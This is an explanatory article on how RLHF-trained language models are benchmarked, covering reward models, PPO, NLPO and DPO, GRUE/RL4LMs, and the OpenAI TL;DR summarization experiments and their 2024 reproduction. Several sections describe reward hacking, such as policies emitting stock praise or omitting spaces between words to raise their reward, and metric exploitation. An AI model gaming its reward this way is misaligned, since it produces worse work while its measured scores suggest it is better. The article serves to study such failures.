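# Shared benchmarks and standard metrics for reinforcement learning from human preferences in language models

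## How language models are trained on preferences, and what can be measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from human preferences. Developers use it when they cannot write down what makes a response good but people can recognise a good one. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games using people's choices between short clips of play. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT established the three-step recipe for language models that ChatGPT made famous later that year. Leading models now go through many more rounds of training, some of them using rewards that a program can compute, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The InstructGPT recipe is still the simplest example for showing what can be measured.

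### The three steps

Developers first train a language model on a large body of web pages to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting model continues a passage instead of answering a question. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush and then fragments about senators, internet gambling and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

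Supervised fine-tuning, the first step, produces most of that change in format. Developers continue the same next-token training on prompts paired with good responses, but count only the model's errors on the response. About 10,000 examples were enough for the InstructGPT recipe; Tülu 3, in 2024, used about a million. Developers do not stop there because good demonstrations are expensive and people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, according to Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

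The second step therefore collects comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, which makes a preference pair. In a pair that Liu and colleagues take from the PRISM dataset, a participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's response, but the label does not record whether this was because of the correct name, the fuller answer or the note of caution.

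Developers then fit a reward model to many such pairs. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects those numbers to choices. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

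If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% probability that the annotator prefers the first (e² / (e² + e¹), or about 7.39 / 10.11). Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A reward of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the raw scores of two reward models are not on the same scale. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the second.

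In the third step the language model becomes the policy, a rule for choosing the next token, and developers optimize it against the reward model. It writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y the policy's response, π the policy and π_ref a reference model, normally the one from the first step. The first term pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly. The second, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from the reference model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the natural logarithm of the probability under the policy divided by the probability under the reference model. If a response is four times as likely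 under the policy as under the reference model, its log ratio is 1.39, and with β set to 0.1 the deduction is about 0.14 of a unit of reward. The deduction is much larger for text that the reference model would almost never produce. The penalty preserves skills the model already had and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is more likely to be accurate.

Several algorithms pursue this objective, and three of them recur in the benchmarks and libraries.

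- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) did most of the early work. It takes small steps, and it stops reinforcing a token once that token's probability has moved past a set band around its old value. It also trains a value model, a further copy of the language model that predicts the reward to expect at each token, so that the update depends on how far a response beat expectations.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the value model. It draws several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
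- Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution, in which a response's reward equals β times the log ratio between the best policy and the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference of two rewards. Developers can therefore put the policy's own log ratios into the formula and train directly on the preference pairs.

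Best-of-N sampling needs no further training of the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. The method works with any policy, but each answer requires N generations.

### What a benchmark can test

A team that reports a better chatbot may have a better algorithm, a better reward model, more data, or faster software that allowed more training. A benchmark can separate these factors only by holding some of them fixed.

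To compare training algorithms, researchers keep the starting model, prompts and reward fixed and vary only the algorithm. GRUE, a suite of language tasks with a reward function for each, is a benchmark of this kind. The final reward is a poor basis for comparison because an algorithm can usually raise it by moving further from the reference model. The standard metric is therefore the reward reached at a given KL distance, so researchers plot reward against distance and compare the curves. Comparing algorithms by training steps would be misleading because, as Lambert notes, a stronger KL penalty can mean more steps to cover the same distance. Methods also differ widely in how far they move from the starting model, with PPO typically moving much further than best-of-N sampling.

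The metric for a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. RewardBench and similar tests report this figure on pairs set aside for testing. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so a correct ordering by 0.01 counts as much as one by 5. The highest achievable accuracy depends on the test set. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly and the true rewards in every pair differ by 1, even a perfect reward model would agree with a new annotator only 73% of the time. Accuracy close to 100% is possible only if one response in each pair is plainly better, or if the test's makers settled the labels in some other way.

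The finished policy has to write its own responses, so it needs a different kind of test. The usual metric is the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a reference response. The judge may be a paid annotator, a member of the public voting on a website, or a language model used in place of a person (an LLM judge). Changing the prompts, the reference or the judge can change the win rate. With 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Win rates also don't always produce a ranking. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human preferences can run in cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The Bradley-Terry model rules out such cycles, so a leaderboard that fits it to votes will rank the models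 even if the preferences have no consistent order.

Training software is measured by throughput, the number of tokens or complete responses it processes per second on given hardware. Throughput matters because PPO and GRPO must keep generating new text as the policy changes, while several large models share limited memory. High throughput is not evidence that the policy is learning well. Two libraries can also implement PPO differently. For instance, Lambert notes that the common practice of dividing the PPO loss by the response length is a coding convention and not part of the formal derivation.

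### The distance from human preference

These metrics measure human preference only indirectly, except for throughput, which does not measure it. The reward in the first metric is the reward model's output. Pairwise accuracy compares that model's preferences with choices that particular annotators made once, between responses that the new policy may never write. A win rate summarizes the verdicts of one judge or pool of judges.

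Human choices are also an imperfect guide to which response is better. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people often prefer assertive answers that are wrong. Annotators also differ in care and expertise. Some researchers account for this by multiplying the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability number for each person. With a reward difference of 1, an annotator with a reliability of 3 picks the higher-reward response 95% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0 picks at random. This method still assumes that everyone would agree if they paid attention. PRISM, which gathered conversations and ratings from 1,500 participants across 75 countries, lets researchers study cases where people would still disagree. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should then be the preferences of the average person, a particular group or each individual. Benchmark makers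 who give each pair one correct label are in effect choosing a target, even if they don't mean to.

Training widens the gap. Suppose response A has a true quality of 2 and a score of 2, while response B has a true quality of 1 but, because of an error in the reward model, a score of 2.5. If responses like B are rare in the test data, pairwise accuracy stays high. But optimizing the policy for high scores will lead it to responses like B. Best-of-N sampling carries the same risk, which grows with N. For this reason, Liu and colleagues hold that accuracy on held-out pairs cannot guarantee a good policy, because the policy moves toward responses that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

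Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, is training past the point where a higher measured reward means better responses. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but its responses are not better. They may be long and confident without being more helpful, or may repeat rare tokens that raise the score.

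Anthropic researchers demonstrated overoptimization in 2022. They split a preference dataset in half, fitted one reward model to each half, trained a policy against the first model and used the second only as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. This check could miss some overoptimization, because a weakness common to both halves of the data, such as a bias toward longer responses, would have raised both scores. Lambert considers overoptimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is always a learned approximation; the KL penalty and other safeguards can only limit it.

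A benchmark score can also rise through contamination, the presence of test prompts or answers in the training data. The Tülu 3 team searched popular open datasets for sequences of eight words or word pieces that also appeared in test prompts. They found prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, in UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used preference datasets, and problems from the MATH benchmark in a popular mathematics collection. Developers who used these datasets could therefore have trained on test prompts without intending to. Exact matching misses near copies, such as a mathematics problem with the numbers changed. Lambert suspects that such near copies explain why some models improved on benchmarks even when reinforcement learning used random rewards.

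Early RLHF results were hard to compare even without these problems. OpenAI and Anthropic trained on preference data they had collected themselves, and OpenAI did not release InstructGPT's weights, so outsiders could not rerun its comparison or swap in another algorithm. Published accounts were also incomplete. The InstructGPT paper gives 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning step but, according to Lambert, does not document whether any had been used in an earlier step. The companies also measured results differently, with OpenAI hiring labelers to rate responses to its own test prompts and Anthropic turning its annotators' comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Scores on one scale cannot be converted to the other. Open research groups could not repeat the work because collecting as much preference data as the companies used cost between $100,000 and $1 million.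 Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the field needs benchmarks mainly because evaluations that rely on people and have no agreed right answer are hard to reproduce.

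## GRUE and RL4LMs, a benchmark released with its own library

In October 2022, Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, a team from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Germany's Fraunhofer IAIS, Cornell University and the University of Washington, gave researchers outside the large companies a common test. They released a software library called RL4LMs, a benchmark that runs on it called GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation), and a new training algorithm called NLPO. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (2022), they investigated whether reinforcement learning was a practical way to train language models. Many researchers then thought it was too unstable, and it was unclear whether it was more useful than collecting more demonstrations.

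### Text generation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning software usually works with an environment, a program that presents a state, accepts an action and returns a new state and a reward. RL4LMs puts language tasks into this form, known formally as a Markov decision process, by treating each generated token as an action.

- The state is the text so far. At the start this is only the prompt, such as the opening of a film review.
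- The action is the next token. The policy picks it from the model's whole vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 32,000 for T5, the two small models that the team trained.
- The environment adds the token to the text, which gives the next state. Chance plays no part in this step.
- The episode ends when the policy produces an end-of-text token or reaches the length limit. Only then does a reward function score the text, usually against a reference text that a person wrote.

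The KL penalty, by contrast, applies at every token. The library adjusts the penalty's weight, β, during training. The user sets a target KL distance, and β rises when the policy's distance is above the target and falls when it is below. In most of the team's experiments, each adjustment changed β by at most 4%.

The team built RL4LMs on two libraries, Hugging Face's collection of language models and Stable-Baselines3, a general package for reinforcement learning. The first version supplied 15 metrics, environments for six tasks, and three algorithms: PPO, NLPO and A2C. A2C is an older method that also trains a value model but, unlike PPO, does not limit the size of its steps. Users choose the task, reward, algorithm and model in a configuration file and can change each one independently.

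Shared code also revealed details that an algorithm's formula doesn't specify. Training often diverged unless the team turned off dropout, a common technique that disables random parts of a network during training. The team also had to sample tokens the same way in training and testing, or a policy with high training rewards did badly on the test.

### Metrics in place of human choices

Any of the 15 metrics can serve as the reward. Unlike RLHF, the first version of GRUE had no reward model fitted to people's choices between responses. Ramamurthy and colleagues instead rewarded the policy with automated metrics, such as a sentiment classifier or ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a text shares with a reference. They treated these metrics as stand-ins for human preference because the better ones correlate with people's ratings. A metric costs less than paid annotators and,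 unlike them, gives every laboratory the same score for the same text. But ROUGE measures resemblance to one person's summary, and a reader may prefer a summary that shares few words with that one.

GRUE sorts its test metrics into preference metrics, which measure success at the task, and naturalness metrics, which are supposed to capture fluency and readability.

| Dataset | Task | Preference metrics | Naturalness metric |
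|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Continue a film review positively | Sentiment classifier | Perplexity |
| CommonGen | Write a sentence that uses all the given words | CIDEr, ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR, coverage | SPICE |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarize a news article | SummaCZS, ROUGE, METEOR, BLEU | BERTScore |
| ToTTo | Describe highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table | SacreBLEU, PARENT | BLEURT |
| IWSLT-17 | Translate English into German | TER, chrF, ROUGE, METEOR, SacreBLEU, BLEU | BERTScore |
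| NarrativeQA | Answer a question about a story | ROUGE, METEOR, BLEU, SacreBLEU | BERTScore |

Most of the preference metrics measure overlap with a reference. The exceptions are coverage (the share of the required words that appear), SummaCZS (an estimate of whether the article supports the summary) and the sentiment classifier. PARENT checks a sentence against both the reference and the table. GRUE classifies BERTScore, BLEURT and SPICE as naturalness metrics, although they measure closeness to a reference more than fluency. BERTScore and BLEURT use language models to compare the output's meaning with the reference's, and SPICE compares the objects and relations that the two texts mention.

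The team used a mix of metrics for most tasks because it expected policies to exploit any single one. But each policy was usually trained on just one metric, so the other scores can reveal side effects. When PPO trained T5 to summarize news with METEOR as the reward, the METEOR score rose from 0.256 to 0.301, while the SummaCZS score for factual consistency fell from 0.654 to 0.527. When training started from a supervised model instead, the same reward raised SummaCZS from 0.654 to 0.726. ROUGE had a different weakness, since copying the first three sentences of the article scored 0.401 on ROUGE-1, close to the 0.410 of a policy that PPO had trained on ROUGE-1 itself.

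On CommonGen, policies that started without supervised training collected reward by repeating the words in the prompt. The team subtracted 1 from the reward for outputs that copied from the prompt, but these policies still exploited the metrics.

Ramamurthy and colleagues' conference version, from March 2023, has seven tasks. It adds DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, and replaces IWSLT-17 with another English–German translation set. It also includes the project's only experiment with real preference pairs. Crowdworkers compared 417 pairs of CommonGen sentences, with three workers per pair, and the team fitted a reward model to the majority choices. The reward model had 11 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the policy it scored. In a second round of comparisons, workers preferred sentences from the policy trained on the reward model in 682 cases and sentences from a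 policy trained on METEOR in 587, a win rate of 54%. The difference was small but statistically significant.

### How NLPO works

NLPO (Natural Language Policy Optimization) is PPO with one addition, which removes unlikely tokens from the policy's choices during training. The team suspected that PPO was unstable on language because the policy has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at each step, most of them irrelevant in context.

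1. The algorithm copies the policy. The copy is the masking policy.
2. At each step the masking policy ranks all tokens by probability. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p, normally 0.9, and every other token gets a probability of zero. If the masking policy gives "great" 50%, "good" 30% and "fun" 15%, only those three survive.
3. The current policy picks the next token from the survivors, with its own probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.
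4. Once a batch of texts is complete, the algorithm scores them, subtracts the KL penalty and updates the policy and the value model exactly as PPO does.
5. After a set number of updates, a fresh copy of the policy replaces the masking policy.

The KL penalty ties the policy to the original model, which may perform poorly on the task, while the mask ties it to a recent version of itself that has already learned something. But if the starting model is bad at the task, the mask removes the tokens that the task needs. For example, a policy trained with NLPO without a supervised start was asked for a sentence with the words apron, cut, hat, kitchen and sausage, and wrote "sausage cut hat cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat".

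### The IMDB numbers

The film-review task shows most clearly what the algorithms do. The 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 is given up to 64 tokens of a review and adds 48 more. A classifier trained on the dataset's sentiment labels scores how positive the text is, from 0 to 1. That score is the reward in training and the preference metric in testing.

The naturalness metric is perplexity. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023), a later paper by two members of the RL4LMs team and others, defines it as a measure of how well the trained model predicts the human-written reference texts. A perplexity of 32 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 32 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A rise in perplexity shows that the model has become worse at predicting ordinary reviews, but perplexity does not directly grade the text that the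 model writes.

| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO | 0.605 | 33.5 |
| NLPO | 0.637 | 32.7 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.859 | 37.6 |

Supervised training on positive reviews raised sentiment by only 0.05, while PPO and NLPO gained more than twice as much and stayed closer to the original perplexity. The comparison favours reinforcement learning because PPO and NLPO were trained on the same score used in the test, and the supervised model was not. PPO with a reward classifier trained on about 2,000 labels reached a sentiment score of 0.598, well above the 0.539 of a supervised model trained on 10,000 positive reviews. This comparison has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the test used a different classifier, but one trained on the same dataset.

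The last row has by far the highest sentiment score, but it is a case of reward hacking. The task was to write a positive continuation of a particular review, and the reward measured only positivity. Without the penalty, the policy learned to write stock praise such as "worth watching" whatever the review was about. Given the start of a review of Ingmar Bergman's war film *Shame*, it added ratings out of five and repeated "I highly recommend these movies!" Its output had about a third fewer distinct two-word sequences than the untrained model's. Human raters agreed with the classifier that its texts were more positive than those of ordinary PPO (4.36 against 3.58), but found them less coherent (3.16 against 3.46).

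Ramamurthy and colleagues' summary table probably has a row out of place here. Their appendix lists a score of 0.859 and a perplexity of 37.6 for NLPO without the penalty, and 0.847 and 40.7 for PPO. The conference version lists 0.838 and 41.9 for PPO. The pattern is the same in all of them, but the damage is easier to see at the higher perplexities, because 37.6 is only about two points worse than the supervised model's perplexity.

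The evidence for NLPO's lead over PPO is weaker. The team picked the best KL target for each algorithm separately. At a target of 0.5, NLPO scored 0.611 and PPO 0.605; at a target of 1.0, the scores were 0.637 and 0.579. Human raters scored the two algorithms almost equally. In the conference version, the gap shrinks to 0.611 against 0.602, with equal perplexity, and PPO is slightly ahead when both start from a supervised model (0.626 against 0.620). These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs of a single algorithm, but the abstract still describes NLPO as more stable and better performing.

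The team also tested the effect of discounting the final reward. Their standard setting reduced it by 5% for each token before the end, so the first of 48 tokens received about 9% of the reward. Most other work, including InstructGPT, gave every token the full reward. When the team trained PPO without the discount on IMDB, the sentiment score rose to 0.651 but perplexity worsened to 41.0. A ranking by sentiment alone would have favored this setting despite its worse perplexity.

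### Reinforcement learning against supervised training

The paper's summary of results supports a narrower claim than its abstract, which says that reinforcement learning is "generally better than supervised methods at aligning LMs to human preferences". For each task, the team recorded whether one training method beat another by automated metrics and, where it had ratings, by human judgment.

| Result | Metrics, 2022 | Raters, 2022 | Metrics, 2023 | Raters, 2023 |
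|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone beats supervised training | 1 of 6 tasks | 1 of 4 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning beats supervised training | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 5 |

Reinforcement learning alone won only on IMDB in the first version, and on IMDB and DailyDialog in the second. It lost badly on CommonGen and ToTTo, where the untrained model could hardly do the task. The KL penalty held the policy close to a model that produced nonsense, and the policy ended up repeating parts of its input. Using the supervised model as both the starting point and the reference for the KL penalty solved this. The results are therefore good evidence for doing supervised fine-tuning first, as InstructGPT had, but poor evidence that reinforcement learning can replace it.

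The gains from the combination were often small. On ToTTo, supervised training followed by NLPO raised PARENT, a leaderboard metric, from 0.583 to 0.596 when PARENT itself was the reward. This was enough for a model with 220 million parameters to top the leaderboard on that metric, ahead of models with 3 billion. The team took this as a sign that reinforcement learning uses parameters efficiently. It also shows how much a small model can gain in rank by training on the metric used to rank it.

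### What human raters found

The team collected human ratings for four of the six tasks, leaving out translation and question answering. It recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid them at least $15 an hour and admitted 56 after a qualifying round. Three workers rated each text on a numbered scale, once for how well it was written and once for how well it did the task. They rated 100 texts per training method on IMDB and CommonGen, and 50 per method on each of the other two tasks.

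Raters who judged news summaries did not have to read the article, although the page hid the rating controls for 15 seconds to encourage reading. They rated journalists' summaries lower for quality (3.77) than the supervised model's (3.99). Raters also agreed only weakly with one another. On IMDB, their agreement on coherence ranged from 0.12 to 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

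Ramamurthy and colleagues found that human ratings usually matched the automated metrics. The main exception was that adding PPO to a supervised model improved its metric scores on every task, but raters preferred the plain supervised model on two of the four. The team suggested that PPO had exploited the metrics in ways that only people noticed.

An example from CommonGen shows how this can happen. Given the words apron, cut, hat, kitchen and sausage, the supervised model wrote, "A man is cutting sausage on an apron in a kitchen." After PPO, the sentence became "A man cutting sausage from a hat on an apron in the kitchen." The second sentence gets full marks for coverage because it uses all five words, but it makes less sense. On average, raters gave the supervised model 4.39 for coherence and the model with PPO 4.14. They had not seen the required words, so they could not give credit for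 including the hat, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Raters' scores also conflicted with the automated metrics on NLPO. On ToTTo without supervised training, the team judged NLPO better than PPO by the automated metrics, but raters put it clearly lower, at 2.25 for coherence against PPO's 2.75. On CommonGen, NLPO's score of 2.00 was also well below PPO's 2.84 and no better than the untrained model's 2.15.

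Some of the wins in the team's human ratings are very small. On ToTTo, supervised training followed by NLPO scored 4.57 for correctness, compared with 4.54 for supervised training alone, and scored 0.01 lower for coherence. The appendix reports the difference in correctness as statistically significant. That is hard to reconcile with the IMDB ratings, where a gap of 0.15 between PPO and supervised training was not significant even with twice as many ratings. The same IMDB result weakens the only win in human ratings for reinforcement learning alone in the first version.

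### What became of the benchmark

Parts of GRUE stayed in use for a while, mostly among researchers connected to the original project. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, from June 2023, tests new variants of PPO on IMDB and CommonGen with the same small models. Ordinary PPO and two of the new variants now all reached a sentiment score of 0.97, so this metric could not distinguish the best algorithms. Perplexity rose to 44.9, from 35.7 for the supervised model. That is worse than the perplexity of the PPO runs without a KL penalty that the RL4LMs team had presented as reward hacking.

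A second fluency metric in the same paper, output perplexity, moved the other way, improving from 6.2 to 3.2. It measures how predictable the policy's text is to a separate language model. Stock praise is very predictable, so a policy that falls back on it can look more fluent by this metric as it gets worse. Whether training appears to have harmed the model therefore depends on which of the two similarly named metrics is used.

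NLPO did not become a standard method. The 2023 paper's experiments omit it and use PPO as the baseline, although two of NLPO's inventors worked on the paper. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a benchmark for tasks that take several turns of interaction, compares PPO with several other methods but not with NLPO. Its makers wanted tasks on which algorithms' results would differ widely and still have room to improve. By then, results on IMDB sentiment neither differed widely nor had room to improve.

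Development of the software stopped early. In June 2026 the code repository for Ai2's *RL4LMs* had 81 commits and no packaged releases. Its last dated update was on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a later, undated update made only minor changes to logging. The project's web page, Ai2's *GRUE (General Reinforced-Language Understanding Evaluation)*, still lists six tasks. For a CommonGen request to write a sentence about an apron and a sausage, the page shows a fragment of film-review text as the supervised model's answer.

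Researchers probably moved away from GRUE more because of ChatGPT's success than because of any flaw in the benchmark. They now wanted to compare assistants that answer open-ended requests, and ROUGE and BLEU are of little use when a request has many good answers and no agreed reference. GRUE also left out the reward model fitted to human choices, which had become the most important part of RLHF. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* already reflects this change. Its third task is summarizing Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human preferences and an LLM judge to compute win rates. Later libraries replaced RL4LMs as the shared code for such experiments.

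## Summarizing Reddit posts, the task on which RLHF was reproduced

GRUE lacked a large set of human comparisons, but one already existed for summarizing Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected it at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which followed the same three steps that InstructGPT used two years later. OpenAI released the 64,832 comparisons and a 1.3-billion-parameter model, so outside researchers could repeat the work and check their results against the original.

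### OpenAI's 2020 experiment

Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) and a short summary. An existing dataset held about 3 million such posts. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, posts of more than 512 tokens, and posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to follow. They kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, which researchers now usually call the TL;DR dataset. They chose it over CNN/Daily Mail, the news dataset in GRUE, because labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary.

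The team hired and trained its own labelers. For each pair of summaries, a labeler first wrote down what they seemed to mean without seeing the post, then compared them on a nine-point scale. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Taking the majority of three labelers gave more reliable labels, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs.

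The main metric was the win rate, or how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the Reddit user's own. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF scored 61%, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

RLHF also made the summaries longer, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. To separate length from other qualities, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices:

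P(model's summary preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × ln(length ratio))))

Here a is the model's advantage over the reference summaries, b is the effect of length, and the length ratio is the model's length divided by the reference's. Setting the ratio to 1 makes its logarithm zero and gives the preference expected at equal length. For example, if a is 0.6 and b is 1, summaries 25% longer than the reference win 69% of the time, and summaries of equal length win 65%. The correction in the experiment was about this size, lowering the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate from about 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

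The experiment also provided early evidence of overoptimization. The team trained several policies against an earlier reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization but less after heavy optimization, and eventually higher rewards corresponded to lower human preference. ROUGE was a worse guide than the reward model, matching labelers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between supervised models' summaries but only about 50%, no better than chance, when both summaries came from a model trained with RLHF.

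### The 2024 reproduction

Outside researchers did not reproduce the experiment until 2024, when Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the whole pipeline on Pythia, a family of open models. They described the work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and published the code, trained models and training logs. They chose summarization because short texts are quick to generate and bad summaries are easy to recognise.

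The team trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with four random seeds, which set the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data. OpenAI had tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of model. Huang and colleagues used a single rate, 0.000003, for supervised training, reward modeling and PPO, which makes the work easier to repeat and gives fewer chances to pick a lucky setting.

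The reproduction showed the same main trends as OpenAI's results. Larger reward models predicted labelers' choices better, with pairwise accuracy of 63%, 67% and 69% at the three sizes. Larger policies also had higher win rates against the Reddit users' summaries, reaching nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. This shows that the open code works, but not that it is better than OpenAI's, because both winning models are more than twice as large. The reproduction also used GPT-3.5 as the judge, whereas OpenAI had used people.

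Running four seeds revealed a failure that a single run could have missed. Two of the 1-billion-parameter policies moved far from the reference model, to KL distances of about 50 and 85. They received higher rewards than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to those written by Reddit users less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to omit the spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

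Pairwise accuracy also varied with the test data. The smallest reward model scored 51% on one batch of OpenAI's validation pairs and 77% on another. The validation set contains 241 pairings of models, compared with 47 in the training set, so a single accuracy figure averages over very different tests.

### Three details that affect training

Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details, most of which do not appear in the formulas for PPO or the reward model. Three of them show how a small coding choice can change what the model learns.

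**Padding and the end-of-text token.** Software processes summaries in batches and pads the shorter ones with extra tokens to make them equal in length. The training loss skips padding because the model should not learn to write it. Many programs use the end-of-text token as padding, so the loss also skips the real end-of-text token that closes each summary, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate padding token.

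**Dropout and PPO's probability ratio.** PPO divides a token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated the response. Before the first update these are the same model, so the ratio should be 1. But dropout disables different parts of the network on each pass, so the same model can give the same token a probability of 20% on one pass and 25% on the next. The ratio is then 1.25. PPO in this setup stops reinforcing a token once its ratio passes 1.2, so it would not reinforce this token even though the policy has not changed. Dropout also adds noise to the KL penalty, which depends on the same probabilities. These two effects probably explain why training in RL4LMs often diverged with dropout on.

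**The reward at the last token.** A reward model produces a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the one at the end-of-text token, where the model has processed the complete summary, so the others have no meaning as rewards. In one of the team's examples, the number is −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the final question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token, so the reward is 0.65. The code finds the end-of-text token by taking the position just before the first padding token. If padding and end-of-text shared a token, the code would select the question mark and return 0.24. A summary that reaches the length limit without an end-of-text token has no valid score, so it receives a fixed reward of −1, which also encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

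### How the DPO paper's evaluation spread

By the time of the reproduction, TL;DR had become one of two standard tests for new training methods. The other was HH-RLHF (Helpful and Harmless), a set of about 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic released in 2022. Each dialogue ends with two alternative responses, and a crowdworker marked which one they preferred.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* and tested it on TL;DR, HH-RLHF and the IMDB task. On TL;DR, they trained the open 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those written by Reddit users. DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO 57%. On HH-RLHF, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and compared its responses with the ones crowdworkers had chosen. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those responses.

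The dialogue test had no strong PPO result to compare with. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but could not find settings at which it beat the base Pythia model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

They also tested the judge on TL;DR. With a simple prompt, they asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important points. In a second prompt, they added that a good summary is concise, because GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did. The table compares each method head-to-head with PPO at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is.

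| Method compared with PPO | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Supervised model | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO at a high temperature | 13% | 12% | 17% |

PPO ranks slightly ahead of DPO with the simple prompt, but DPO leads with the concise prompt, which the team used for its main results. People also preferred DPO, but a researcher using only the simple prompt would have concluded that PPO was better. The other two methods rank below PPO with both prompts and in people's choices, so the choice of prompt matters most when methods are close.

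Other researchers could easily copy the whole procedure. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) uses the DPO paper's judge prompts for both datasets, and *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) adapts the dialogue prompt. Huang and colleagues replaced the summary prompt's sentence about concision with an instruction to consider accuracy, coverage and coherence. Their best PPO model won nearly 80% of comparisons, while PPO in the DPO paper won 57% with a model of similar size. Better training may explain some of this gap, but so may the different judge and the changed prompt.

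### Short outputs, one domain and noisy labels

Both tasks call for short responses. TL;DR summaries have at most 48 tokens, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, reports that responses in that dataset average about 70 tokens. Neither dataset can show whether a method works on a long report or a large piece of code.

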